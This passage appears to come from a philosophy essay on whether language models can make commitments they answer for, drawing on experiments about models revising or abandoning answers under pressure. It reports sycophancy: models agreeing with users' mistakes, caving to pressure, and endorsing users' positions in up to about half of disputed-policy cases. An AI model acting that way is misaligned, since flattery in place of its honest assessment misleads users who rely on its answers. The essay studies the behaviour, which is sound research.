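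Next, Muhammad told Claude to assume that long-term studies had found that AI companions worsen mental health and increase social withdrawal. Claude replied that these findings conflicted with its earlier claim and that a ban would become easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread. Muhammad objects that Claude never said its claim about comfort was false. In Muhammad's view, Claude described how a reasonable person would revise her views without revising its own.

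But Muhammad's studies were only hypothetical. If Anil asks Ruth to suppose that a magnet picks up her coin, she should say that she would withdraw her claim if that happened, but she shouldn't withdraw it yet. And even if real studies showed harm on average, some people could still find comfort.

One answer also shows little because the model might have answered differently if sampled again. The question was about policy, where people can weigh the same facts differently, and no human answered the same prompts for comparison. Testing Muhammad's conclusion would require many questions, repeated runs, real evidence, and later questions to check whether the model still used the claim it had supposedly withdrawn.

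### Who would be bound

Muhammad concedes that many people would have hedged as Claude did, but says that others can later hold a person to what she said. With Claude, "the continuity is mostly something we supply as readers." This raises the question of what a commitment would bind if a model made one.

One candidate is the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training and shared by all its conversations. The same weights can produce "The coin is copper" for Ruth and "The coin is steel" for Anil. Neither person's objection changes the weights, so it is hard to see how they could withdraw anything.

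A single conversation is a better candidate, because it contains a record of what the model has said, which the model can defend or correct. Smolin and Wilder found that different passages of reasoning lead one model to different probabilities, which is also some reason to treat conversations separately. But once the user stops writing, nothing is left to defend or correct what the model said.

Users usually think they are talking to a character, such as Claude, that they meet again in every conversation. A character can have stable positions. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5 never asserted a number that nobody could know. We might reasonably hold the character to a general policy of not inventing figures, but without a record it can't answer for what it told Ruth on Friday.

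Forgetting a commitment doesn't cancel it. If Ruth lost her memory over the weekend, the museum's curator could still show her the report from Friday and ask whether she stood by it. A user can do the same with a model by pasting its earlier answer into a new conversation.

Nikeghbal and colleagues' results suggest a problem with this. Models were more likely to give up a correct answer when told that an argument for a wrong one was their own, from an earlier session. The increase averaged 7.1 percentage points and was 18.7 for one model. Each model had written the argument, but only because the researchers had instructed it to argue for that answer. A person could remember and explain this. The models gave extra weight to their supposed past opinions, as someone bound by earlier commitments might, but had no way of checking whether they had ever held them.

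An agent with a reliable memory could look up what it had told Ruth, find out why it had said it, and send her a correction. Its developer might replace the underlying model without erasing the record, much as a company replaces its staff. Of the four candidates, this agent is the one others could most easily hold to what it has said.

*Asymmetric Communication* objects that no behaviour could show that a system has undertaken a commitment, because undertaking one depends on the system's position in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in that position. Behaviour may not be enough, but it is relevant to whether a person or machine should be given that position. Adults start asking a child for reasons partly because she can give them, and they could decide on similar grounds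 whether to treat a machine as answerable.

### What feedback teaches

Ma and colleagues' experiments also bear on whether training on feedback teaches a model norms or only changes how often it behaves in certain ways. Ma and colleagues trained their four models to keep correct answers under pressure. Where this worked, it often made the models worse at accepting evidence. On one set of factual claims, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also corrected mistakes 49 to 54 points less often. Training models to accept evidence sometimes made them give in to pressure more often, and training them to do both only partly solved the problem.

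Someone who had learned the norm of changing her mind only for good reasons would improve at both. These models seem to have learned to change their answers either more often or less often, largely regardless of the reasons. That supports the view that training shapes regularities, at least for small models. The larger models in Yang and colleagues' study behaved more like a person who understands the norm, since they gave in less when they could check the answer.

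Training can also change how a model responds to criticism without teaching it anything about reasons. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained on reactions that expressed either a high or a low opinion of their own competence. Those trained on the low opinion were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after someone told them they were wrong. The models weren't just copying the training text, so the result gives some support to functionalists who think the models acquired a belief about themselves. But children who think they are stupid may also give up too easily, and stopping for that reason isn't the same as recognising a good objection.

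Sycophancy also counts against Arai and Tsugawa's claim that raters' preferences determine what a model ought to say. Researchers trace sycophancy partly to human raters who prefer answers that agree with them. If raters' preferences determined what a model ought to say, a model that agreed with a user's mistake to please the user would be doing what it ought to do. Developers call this a fault because they hold the model to a standard that the ratings reflect imperfectly.

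Children also learn partly from approval and correction, so a model trained with rewards could still have learned norms. The evidence that it had would be stronger if it applied the same standard to new cases, to other speakers and to its own earlier answers, including when a user would prefer otherwise.

Current models give mixed results on that test. In Yang and colleagues' conversations about disputed policies, Grok 4.3 ended up endorsing the user's position in 0.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4 per cent. This suggests that when a model can't check an answer, whether it keeps its position depends largely on what its developer trained it to do. Children raised in different families also learn different rules, but they can later question those rules and give some up.
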